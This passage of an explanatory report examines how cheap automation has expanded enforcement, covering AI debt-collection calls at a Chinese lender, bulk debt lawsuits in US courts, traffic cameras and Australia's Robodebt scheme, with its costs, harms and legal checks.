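| 360 | 0.7 |

By day 5, the AI had collected about a quarter less than the human callers. Human callers then closed nearly all of the gap within a month, but a small part remained after a year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

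Choi and colleagues suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the first conversation, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. To test whether any ineffective first call does lasting damage, the researchers also looked at first calls made on weekends or by inexperienced staff. Those calls also brought in less money at first, but the difference disappeared within days. But they still worked far better than the AI's calls, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

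A second comparison covers debts just above and below 300 yuan. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with AI permanently, while people took over slightly larger ones by day 6. AI was 9 points behind after a month and 5 points behind after a year.

The AI may have caught up partly through persistence. Human collectors called more often than the AI at first, but much less often as the debts aged. The AI kept calling each person who still hadn't paid almost twice a day for the whole year, or roughly 600 times. That rate is nearly double the weekly limit in the US Regulation F, which covers collection agencies and debt buyers but generally not lenders collecting their own loans.

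An extra AI call cost the lender almost nothing. Human callers cost between 1.1 and 1.3 yuan in fixed salary per minute on the phone during the first two months. Net of salaries, the AI's disadvantage on small debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, human callers still brought in more when the researchers weighted the results by the amount owed. These estimates leave out the cost of developing the AI and of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

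### Why a worse caller can make more calls

A firm may prefer people for large debts and still use AI to reach borrowers it would otherwise have ignored. Take the earlier costs of $60 for 30 human call attempts and $3 for 30 AI attempts, and suppose the AI recovers a fifth less money, a bigger gap than the Chinese lender saw after a year. If R is what human callers would recover on average, the firm earns

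R − 60 with human callers, or 0.8R − 3 with AI

AI is the better choice whenever R is below $285, and it is worth using at all whenever R is above $3.75.

| Average recovery by human callers (R) | If only people can call | If AI can call too |
|---|---|---|
| Under $3.75 | Nobody calls | Nobody calls |
| $3.75 to $60 | Nobody calls | AI calls |
| $60 to $285 | People call | AI calls |
| Over $285 | People call | People call |

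The debt with an average recovery of $36 falls in the second row. Calling about it would lose $24 with a human collector but earns $25.80 with the AI. If the AI became as good as a human collector, it would also take over the large debts, but the lower threshold would only fall from $3.75 to $3. In this example, the AI's skill mainly affects how many collectors lose their jobs, while its cost determines how many more debtors get calls.

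The Chinese lender divided its work in much this way, giving the smallest debts to AI. That fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that more people got calls. Choi and colleagues give no figures from before 2018, when staff may have called the same borrowers with small debts.

Their data also end in 2023, so the experiments provide little evidence about the much more fluent voice systems now available. Most newer research has been done in the laboratory. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge*, built a system that picks its replies from a library of real collectors' conversations at a major Chinese bank. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models in simulated negotiations and found that they conceded more than human negotiators. Neither paper shows how real borrowers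 respond to a current AI voice on the phone.

Better speech might not be enough if people don't mind disappointing a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold as many loan renewals as proficient staff did, but 80% fewer when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. Once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with all of them.

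US call rules already apply to AI voices in two ways. Regulation F counts the calls a collector places, whether a person or an AI speaks. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so a caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent. That may not stop many collectors, because under an earlier commission ruling, borrowers who put a cellphone number on a credit application have generally consented to calls about that debt.

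### Lawsuits from a database

A private collector usually needs a court judgment before it can take money from someone's wages or bank account, unlike a government that can withhold benefits to recover a debt. Suing used to take a lot of a lawyer's time. But debt complaints are much alike, so ordinary software can fill in a template with names, balances and account numbers from a database. Filing many suits in the same court further reduces the cost of each one.

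The plaintiff often has to supply an affidavit, a sworn statement that its records support the claim. In *Midland Funding v. Brent*, which a federal court in Ohio decided in 2009, an employee of Midland, one of the largest debt buyers, testified to signing 200 to 400 computer-generated affidavits a day. Over an eight-hour day, that allows 72 to 144 seconds for each, too little time for a meaningful review.

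Plaintiffs seldom lost a case over careless paperwork, because few defendants challenged it. According to *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), a report by the US research and policy nonprofit Pew Charitable Trusts, fewer than 10% of people sued for debt had a lawyer. Where data were available, more than 70% of the suits ended in a default judgment, which means the defendant did not respond and the plaintiff won without the court examining the facts.

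Pew found that debt suits rose from less than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or from about one in nine civil cases to one in four. The total for other civil cases stayed at roughly 12.9 million, so debt suits accounted for nearly all of the growth in civil cases.

Pew points to two trends that accompanied this rise. Household debt nearly tripled between 1999 and 2016, and the value of the debts that debt buyers purchased grew from $6 billion in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013. This sixteenfold increase in purchased debt would very likely have led to more lawsuits even with no change in technology. But firms will buy old debts only if they can collect them cheaply, so dialers and bulk lawsuits may have caused some of the growth in debt sales.

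### Is AI behind the new surge?

Debt collection lawsuits dropped during the pandemic and have since climbed quickly. In the 12 states and territories that reported a category made up largely of debt suits, filings rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary counts in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. Massachusetts had 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, up more than 60% in two years, and three debt buyers filed over half of them (GBH News, 2026). Alaska's debt cases rose from 1,869 in the first nine months of 2022 to 3,447 in the same months of 2025 (Petersburg Pilot, *The number of debt collection cases in Alaska state courts is soaring*, 2025).

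Comparisons with 2022 exaggerate the rise because filings were unusually low that year. The Journalist's Resource reports that Connecticut, North Dakota and Texas had about 20% more debt cases in 2024 than in 2019, while Indiana, Wisconsin and Virginia had not returned to their 2019 levels. The increase since then looks more like real growth. St. Louis County, Missouri, had nearly twice as many debt filings in 2025 as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

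Contract cases, which include many debt suits, have risen while injury and real estate cases have not, according to Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). She told the legal news service Law360 that nothing in the economy accounted for the difference, and she suspects that AI is part of the explanation (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*).

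The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation very well. Contract filings grew 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the larger rise happened almost entirely before most law firms had a chatbot to draft filings. Injury cases are also a poor comparison, because the end of pandemic relief for borrowers would increase debt suits without affecting car accidents.

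Debt buyers have also had plenty of bad debt to buy. The *2025 Annual Report* of Encore Capital Group, Midland's parent company, calls current US conditions "a highly productive phase of the credit cycle". In the third quarter of 2025, lenders wrote off card balances at an annual rate of 4.17%. Encore spent $1.17 billion on US debts that year, and its worldwide collections rose 20% (Encore Capital Group, 2026).

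AI may still have contributed. A report by the legal-data company Lex Machina, as described by Legal Newsline, lists automation and AI among the causes of a nearly 30% rise in one year in Los Angeles and Orange counties. Robinson told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts, but said courts have no way to track it. Templates had already made complaints easy to draft, so a language model probably saves less work on drafting than it would on choosing whom to sue or finding the right records.

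Data on the sums sought could help narrow this down. If cheaper filing lowered the threshold for suing, the added suits should be for smaller sums than the old ones. The dates when the largest filers changed their software would also help, because a few firms account for much of the increase. In Indiana, the ten largest filers brought 28% of debt suits in 2019 and 47% in 2024. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 across the four states for which Pew had data. If that one company decided to sue more readily, the result could look like a national trend.

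### If more people answered

In Oregon, fewer than 4% of people sued for debt file an answer, according to the Debt Collection Lab, a research project that tracks these lawsuits. The Juneau Independent cites a New York Times analysis that found collectors might come to see lawsuits as unprofitable if more people defended themselves.

Suppose a suit earns the buyer $60 on average if the defendant does nothing, and loses $500 in lawyers' time if the defendant fights. If 4% of defendants fight, the average profit is $37.60 per suit. The profit disappears once about 11% fight. But the buyer can drop any suit that a defendant fights. If this limits the loss to $100 in fees, suing stays profitable until nearly 38% of defendants fight.

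AI could help more debtors respond to lawsuits, since a chatbot can draft an answer in minutes, but there is not yet good evidence that many are using it this way. Law360 reports that a federal court in Connecticut set aside a default judgment at the request of a man without a lawyer, even though his AI-generated filing cited cases that did not exist. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes research linking AI to more filings by people without lawyers, but not to more wins. Jason Tashea of NCSC told MLex that the research had not proved that AI caused the extra filings. But a debtor may not need to win, because any valid answer prevents an automatic judgment and makes the suit more expensive.

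Courts could also make weak suits less profitable by checking them. NCSC finds that courts are falling behind on new cases, but a default judgment takes so little work that a shortage of judges may not slow debt suits much. Connecticut has required fuller documentation from plaintiffs since 2011. Debt Collection Lab researchers examined 88 suits that debt buyers filed there in 2021 and 2022. They found that none met all the requirements, yet the buyers had won default judgments in most.

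AI might save the court's time instead of the collector's. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 188 California debt cases that had ended in default judgments. Of these, 32% had defects requiring amendment, and 4% had defects so serious that the court should not have granted judgment. The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case file and cites the relevant passages. In a simulated court, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than a quarter. A court could use that time to issue default judgments faster, or to examine files it now approves unread, which would give debt buyers a reason to stop filing the worst ones.

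## Traffic cameras in the United States

Cameras that photograph speeding cars and red-light runners let a city fine drivers without posting an officer at the roadside. Although this makes enforcement cheaper, most American cities do not have the cameras. The number of US communities with red-light cameras has fallen by about a third since 2012, while the number with speed cameras has more than doubled since 2015. Public opposition was a major reason for the decline in red-light cameras, though some programs closed because they no longer covered their costs. Most of these cameras apply a fixed rule and do not use AI.

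### From a sensor to a fine

A red-light camera is connected to the traffic signal and to sensors just before the stop line. It photographs cars that cross after the light turns red, often with a grace period of up to half a second. Police officers or authorized civilians normally check every image before a ticket goes out, according to *Red light running*, an overview by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. A speed camera measures a car's speed with radar, lasers or detectors in the road. It usually photographs only drivers going at least 10 or 11 miles per hour over the limit, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organization.

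In most states, a camera ticket is a civil fine that adds no points to the driver's license. Some states hold the car's owner responsible no matter who was driving, while others presume the owner was driving but let the owner deny it. Owners can also appeal, for example if someone had stolen the car.

In San Francisco, two people screen each speed camera image. ABC7 News' *SFMTA explains discrepancies in data* quotes a city official who said the city also needs a clear license plate and a matching address to send a notice, so it sends far fewer notices than there are speeders.

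Human review therefore continues, but it takes much less time than a traffic stop. In one study that IIHS cites, a driver ran a red light about every 20 minutes at each of five busy intersections in Fairfax, Virginia, so an officer watching one intersection could write at most about three tickets an hour. If two screeners each need 20 seconds per image, an hour of staff time covers 90 images. Even if they rejected half, the city would issue 15 times as many tickets per hour of staff time.

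### San Francisco's fivefold rise

San Francisco began fining drivers with speed cameras in August 2025. The city's traffic citations of all kinds rose from 26,000 in 2024 to 122,000 in 2025, according to San Francisco Chronicle figures cited in *Speed cameras are working* (2026), a post by the local advocacy group GrowSF. Speed cameras issued 91,000 of the 2025 citations in five months, while police wrote only about 20,000 all year. Excluding speed cameras, the 2025 total was about 31,000, slightly more than the year before, so the cameras added to other tickets instead of replacing them.

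The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the change because police ticketing had collapsed in earlier years, and the 2025 total only returned the city to its level in the mid-2010s. It also understates the change because the speed cameras issued fines for less than half the year. At the same pace, they would have issued about 218,000 in twelve months. The city also sent nearly 500,000 warnings between September and December, according to *San Francisco speed cameras are slowing drivers down, SFMTA reports* (Madden, 2026).

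San Francisco's transportation agency expects the five-year program to cost $7.4 million, according to *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (SFMTA, 2026). At 218,000 citations a year, that is about $7 per citation, while the smallest fine is $50. Cost gives the city little reason to limit the program, but state law allows cameras at only 33 locations and lets the city spend the fines only on the program itself and on safer streets.

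In New York City, too, state law became the next bottleneck. The city's speed cameras issued more than 445,000 tickets in 2014, while officers wrote nearly 118,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Speed Camera Tickets Bring Nearly $17M in Revenue for NYC* (2015). The state first allowed cameras in 20 school zones. It raised the limit to 140 in 2014 and 750 in 2019, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2022), but the cameras could run only on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

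In August 2022, New York State let New York City run its speed cameras around the clock. The cameras' weekly hours rose from 80 to 168, and tickets rose 70%. Streetsblog New York City's *Sin City* (2022) reported 513,777 tickets in the first three weeks, more than in all of 2014.

### Fewer red-light programs, more speed cameras

IIHS tracks camera programs mainly through news reports, so its counts can miss programs that start or end without coverage. The table combines counts from HLDI and two IIHS sources, *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) and *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows*, with figures from Automotive Fleet, Claims Journal (2015) and CDC's *Automated Red Light Camera Enforcement*.

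| Date | Communities with red-light cameras | Communities with speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | | 4 |
| 2000 | 25 | |
| 2012 | 533 | |
| 2015 | 467 | 138 |
| January 2022 | 338 | |
| 2023 | | 211 |
| 2025 | 351 | |
| January 2026 | | 342 |

Red-light camera programs spread quickly for about a decade, as one would expect of cheap enforcement, and then more of them closed than opened. Most of the decline had happened by 2022. Speed-camera programs spread more slowly at first, but their number has risen by more than half since March 2024, when there were 222. One likely reason is federal funding. Zukowski (2024) reports in *Automated Traffic Enforcement is Growing* that a 2021 law let states spend some federal highway-safety funds on speed cameras outside school zones.

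The two counts add up to 605 programs in 2015 and 693 now, so camera enforcement has grown somewhat. The number of fines may have grown much more, because New York counts as one community no matter how many tickets it sends.

### When drivers slow down

A fine can change how its recipient drives. In San Francisco, the share of drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit at camera sites fell from 11% to 2% within a year. In New York, the average fixed camera produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* program.

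Each camera therefore tends to reduce the number of violations it can record. The total recorded can still grow if the city adds or improves cameras. SFMTA sent more warnings and citations in early 2026 than in late 2025, even though fewer people were speeding, partly because better cameras caught a larger share of speeders.

A camera that works well may also stop paying for itself. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to run and the city keeps $50 per ticket. At 20 tickets a day, it brings in $365,000 a year. If drivers improve and it issues only 4 a day, it brings in $73,000 and loses money, though it has cut violations by 80%. IIHS lists falling citations among the common reasons for ending red-light programs, along with unpaid fines, revenue that cities must share with the state, and community opposition. IIHS does not report how many programs ended for each reason, so the fall in the number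 of programs since 2012 is not a simple measure of public anger.

### Crashes and deaths

More tickets probably mean fewer injuries. A Campbell Collaboration review of 38 controlled before-and-after studies, which IIHS summarizes, estimated that red-light cameras reduce injury crashes by 20%. Critics are right that the cameras also cause rear-end crashes, because some drivers brake hard to avoid a ticket. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) pooled 35 studies and estimated that, without automatic braking in cars, the cameras would raise rear-end crashes by 21% but lower total crashes by 7%. Injury crashes fall by more than total crashes because side impacts are usually more dangerous than rear-end ones.

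Deaths from red-light running seem to rise when cities turn off their cameras. IIHS researchers compared 14 large cities that ended their red-light camera programs between 2010 and 2014 with cities that kept theirs. In the cities that ended them, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes was 30% higher than the researchers would have expected with the cameras on. National deaths in such crashes also rose, from 696 in 2012 to 811 in 2016, but this is much weaker evidence. IIHS's *New guidelines for automated enforcement programs emphasize safety* says that other factors, especially the economic recovery, probably played a significant part.

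A 2010 Cochrane Collaboration review found that speed cameras reduced fatal and serious-injury crashes nearby by 11% to 44%. City figures are harder to interpret. New York reported 14% fewer injuries and deaths at sites where it installed cameras in 2022, but cities often choose sites with bad crash records, and some of those would have improved anyway after a few unlucky years. San Francisco's traffic deaths fell from 43 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, but its cameras issued fines at only 33 locations, and only in the last five months of 2025, so they can't account for much of the drop.

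A ban on cameras can therefore protect drivers from fines and still leave people less safe.

### Bans, ballots and courts

Eight states prohibit red-light cameras, eight prohibit speed cameras, and six of these prohibit both, according to the insurer The General's *Traffic enforcement cameras are on the rise*. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, after its governor had opposed them for years. His office cited two economists who had found an increase in rear-end crashes.

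Arizona, where speed cameras began in 1987, voted to restrict them in November 2026. The governor had vetoed a ban in an earlier legislative session, so opponents of the cameras in the legislature put the question to voters. Proposition 319 passed with 61% of the vote, as ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026) reports. The measure bars any city without a signed contract by the end of 2026 from using speed or red-light cameras. Cities with a contract must get their own voters' approval to continue, and must get it again every ten years, according to a legislative summary, the Arizona House of Representatives' *SCR1004*. If voters refuse, the city has 90 days to switch the cameras off.

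The measure soon affected Tucson, which had until the end of the year to sign a contract or lose the option. *Tucson City Council votes down potential return of speed cameras* (Cree, 2026) reports that council members declined to bring cameras back, citing low public support.

Much of the campaign was about who decides to fine somebody. State senator Wendy Rogers, who sponsored the measure, wrote in *Vote YES on Prop 319 to BAN Photo Radar. It's a Scam!* that a machine decides with no officer involved, and that camera companies split the ticket money with cities. The first claim seems to conflict with the standard practice that IIHS describes, in which a person reviews the violation, although that person may be a civilian. The second raises a fair concern, because a company that earns money from each ticket has a reason to want more tickets, whether or not they make the road safer.

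Corruption gave people another reason to distrust the camera companies. In 2016 a federal jury convicted John Bills, a former Chicago transportation official, of taking bribes from Redflex, the city's red-light camera supplier. Chicago still uses cameras, but Automotive Fleet says a scandal there added to skepticism about them generally.

Courts have objected to how some cities issued fines. In *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), the Missouri Supreme Court struck down a red-light ordinance that made car owners prove they had not been driving. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeals court ruled that a city could not let its contractor decide which images an officer would see. But in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court allowed contractors to sort images as long as an officer makes the final decision.

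The Florida cases are relevant to any rule that requires a person to approve each action. Officers who had to look at every raw image would spend much of their time on cars that had done nothing wrong. If a contractor removes those images first, an officer can approve a ticket in seconds, and the approval requirement does little to limit the number of fines.

### Fines that voters notice

Many people receive camera fines by mail, and they can vote against the officials responsible. In Arizona, this was enough to limit camera enforcement, even though it costs cities little. By contrast, customers whom banks report to the government never find out, so they have no particular reason to object.

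These conditions make a political check possible but don't guarantee one. San Francisco drivers also get their fines by mail, yet the city's supervisors voted 10–1 in July 2026 to ask the state to expand the program (Hopkins, 2026, *Supervisors urge California to expand S.F. speed-camera program*). Santa Monica's council approved red-light cameras 7–0 in September (Alin, 2026, *Santa Monica Votes 7-0 for Red-Light Cameras & Traffic Safety Overhaul*). A 2025 California law had made red-light camera violations civil, with lower fines and no license points (Casuso, 2026, *City Poised to Install Red-Light Cameras*). That may have made approval easier, since people may put up with more enforcement if each penalty is milder.

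Opinion also varies by place. In a 2021 national survey, 45% of drivers supported using speed cameras to ticket people driving more than 10 miles per hour over the limit on residential streets. In Montgomery County, Maryland, where cameras had been running for over seven years, 62% favored them on such streets. People may have come to support the cameras after living with them, or counties with more sympathetic residents may have been more likely to keep them.

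Traffic cameras alone cannot show which of the three conditions matters most, because the number of people affected, notice to them and their chance to vote nearly always occur together here. A useful comparison would be a program that watches just as many drivers without telling them. The State Press' *Proposition 319* (2026) notes that the measure did not cover license-plate readers, which record passing cars without sending anyone a fine. This is consistent with the idea that notice matters, but legislators chose what the measure would cover, and Arizonans could not vote on plate readers separately.

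## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The software behind the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, matched the records of two government agencies and applied fixed rules, not AI, to the differences. By late 2016 the government said it was starting income reviews about 50 times as fast as before, which it could do only because it had stopped checking whether the debts were real.

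A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. Unless another source is named, the account below follows the Commission's overview, as reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

### The old reviews

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, which pays the benefits and was at the time part of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker. For years before Robodebt, the department compared the two sets of records to find recipients who had declared less than their employers had reported.

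A discrepancy led only to an inquiry. Each year, officers selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more specific payment details. The department might claim a debt only after this step.

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that officers seldom estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging earnings over a longer period, and usually did so only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the estimate was reliable.

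### A letter instead of an officer

Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure became the main evidence of what a person had earned, and the department could claim a debt without anyone confirming it. The recipient got a letter with instructions to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt from the result.

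The department then took the money out of the person's current benefits. If the person no longer received benefits, it could use debt collectors or seize a tax refund. It also routinely added a 10% penalty without evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

This moved most of the work from the officer to the recipient. People had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. According to The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’* (2017), a leaked memo instructed staff to refer people to the website and not to process these cases themselves.

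About 60% of the 2,600 people in two 2015 trials did not respond to the letters they were sent, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Not responding was enough to establish the debt, as it is in the default judgments that private debt buyers win, except that the government didn't need to go to court.

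### Half a year's wages spread over a year

Suppose a person earns A$13,000 from July to December, loses the job, and lives on benefits from January to June. The person earned A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the 13 on benefits, so owes nothing. But employers did not have to give dates more exact than the tax year, which runs from July to June. If the employer gave only the tax year, the software would divide A$13,000 by 26 and treat the person as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those on benefits.

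The size of the resulting debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as earnings rise. For a person who correctly declared no earnings while on benefits, it is

D = m × t × (Y/n − a)

where m is the number of fortnights on benefits, t is the benefit lost per extra dollar earned, Y is the income the employer reported, n is the number of fortnights it is spread over, and a is what a recipient may earn in a fortnight before losing any benefit. (This assumes that the averaged income is above a, but not high enough to wipe out the whole benefit.) If a is A$100 and t is 50 cents, the debt is 13 × 0.5 × A$400, or A$2,600. The penalty brings it to A$2,860.

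An honest reply could produce the same debt. Someone who logged in and correctly confirmed earning A$13,000 that year got no warning that the system would average the figure over the whole year.

Averaging can also hide an overpayment. With the same a and t, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit, but averaging gives A$100 in each fortnight and no loss. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Commission, points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

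The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts officers calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The percentage does not show how large the errors were or how many were in the government's favor. Still, the department had good reason not to treat an averaged figure as proof.

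By January 27, 2017, the government had used income averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

### Twenty thousand a week

The government presented the volume as a success. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibits include a document from November 23, 2016 titled "New technology helps raise $4.5 million in welfare debts a day". The Guardian's *Acoss criticises government's 'appalling' jail threats to welfare recipients* (2016) reported that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, said the department was starting 20,000 compliance interventions a week, up from 20,000 a year.

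That is a 52-fold rise in interventions, each of which began with a letter about a discrepancy and did not always lead to a debt. It also compares a weekly rate with a yearly total. ABC News' *Centrelink's debt recovery system working, Human Services Minister Alan Tudge says* (2017) reported nearly 170,000 notices between July 2016 and early January 2017. At 20,000 a week, the department would have sent that many in less than nine weeks, so it can't have kept up that rate for most of the period. The Australian National Audit Office's *Human Services Compliance Strategies* found that the department missed its targets for compliance activity in every year from 2015–16 to 2017–18.

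The baseline of 20,000 a year seems to cover only reviews of income discrepancies. Human Services told a senator that it had completed 312,651 interventions under its budget measures in 2014–15, which led to 46,201 debts, according to the Department of Human Services' *Integrity Measures*. The income reviews grew enormously, but the department's compliance work as a whole did not grow 52-fold.

The sums claimed rose much less than the number of interventions. SBS reported that the daily amount rose from A$295,000 to A$4.5 million, or about 15-fold. If both comparisons cover the same kind of review, the average amount per intervention fell by about 70%. This drop would be expected if the agency used to examine the largest discrepancies first and then lowered its threshold. The daily amounts measure what the department claimed rather than what it collected. According to another SBS report,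 the department claimed more than 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016, but had collected only A$24 million of the A$300 million it said people owed.

The 133,000 debts were nearly 80% of the notices sent, and the department gave a similar figure for completed reviews. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which understates the problem because a debt counted as a success even if it was calculated by averaging and the person had never seen the letter. Under the revised scheme that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a first letter had no debt claimed against them.

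### Who paid

The Commission wrote that the scheme had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money." Some first learned of a debt when a collector contacted them. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

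The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission about what the scheme had done to their sons. The Commission also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter, and was confident there had been others. Nobody has a reliable total, and probably nobody could now compile one.

Estimates of how many people the scheme affected vary. In the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from some 526,000 people. An earlier report, *Accountability and justice*, gives figures of A$1.73 billion and about 433,000 people. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

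The Commission also says that the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in total. This figure probably includes the refunds, although the Commission's wording suggests that they are separate. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, described A$1.7 billion as the total of debts either refunded or written off.

The scheme also lost money. In May 2015 the government promised that a package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. The Commission put the scheme's actual savings at A$406 million and its costs, including winding it back, at A$971 million, for a net cost of A$565 million.

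Later settlements added to the scheme's cost. The government settled a first class action for A$112 million, but the inquiry then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account. *Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The compensation averages about A$3,800 per person. In September, Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, part of a plan to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

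SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure seems to add the two settlements to the A$1.751 billion in canceled debts. It therefore includes a great deal of money the government was never owed, and is not comparable with the Commission's net cost.

### Why appeals did not stop it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said the government would not change how it assessed income.

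Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which canceled their debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. A debt buyer can similarly drop a lawsuit when the defendant fights it. In both situations, an individual challenge can succeed without changing how the organization treats people who do not complain.

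A second recipient, Deanna Amato, finally got a ruling. The government settled her case in November 2019, after its own senior legal adviser concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and the Federal Court declared the same. The government stopped claiming debts based solely on averaged income that month and closed the scheme in June 2020, more than five years after the first legal warning.

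The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department as it prepared the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading a government watchdog. It cleared Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. Canberra Daily reports that neither official will face charges because the commission judged there was too little admissible evidence.

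### A bottleneck or a safeguard?

Under the old process, officers spent time handling paperwork and finding out what people had actually earned. If software had taken over only the paperwork, it would have removed a bottleneck and kept the check on earnings as a safeguard.

To illustrate how much difference this makes with made-up figures, suppose each old review took one hour of paperwork and four hours of checking, and software cuts the paperwork to six minutes.

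| Process | Staff time per case | Cases a year with the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Officers check and do the paperwork | 5 hours | 20,000 |
| Officers check, software does the paperwork | 4 hours 6 minutes | About 24,400 |
| Nobody checks, officers do the paperwork | 1 hour | 100,000 |
| Nobody checks, software does the paperwork | 6 minutes | 1,000,000 |

Automation alone increases the number of cases by 22%. Dropping the checks alone increases it fivefold, and doing both increases it fiftyfold. Other figures would give different results, but as long as checking takes up most of the time spent on each case, software that leaves the checks in place can't increase volume much.

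The order of events supports this explanation, because Human Services abandoned its old standard of proof before it automated the process. It began a manual version of the scheme in July 2015, a year before the online system started. Staff still worked on the cases, but they now relied on the tax data whenever a person did not respond. The Attorney-General's Department reports a dramatic increase in averaging under this manual program.

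Putting people back into the process did not restore that standard. In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, Tudge added a manual step before the system could use averaging. The online system also worked so poorly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. Yet in the three financial years from 2017–18, between 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging. Reviewers who applied the averaging rule correctly could not catch debts that were wrong because the rule itself was faulty. According to a whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

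The department seems to have dropped the checks mainly because it had promised savings it could not deliver with them. Its compliance branch was already under pressure in 2014 to carry out more reviews. The 2015 proposal promised A$1.1 billion from 866,857 possible overpayments in three past years. At 20,000 reviews a year, the old process would have taken 43 years to review them. The Commission found that the head of Human Services knew the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging and that the proposal would mislead Cabinet.

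The government could instead have hired more officers. The promised savings were about A$1,270 per case, so checking every case would have looked profitable even if a full check had cost, say, A$300. But the savings estimate was much too high. A discrepancy often did not mean an overpayment, and officers were probably already recovering most of the money through the 20,000 or so files they examined each year. Proper checks would have shown that the remaining cases were worth far less than the government had promised. The Commission could not say how many of the debts would have been less than the cost of recovering them once recipients had produced their payslips.

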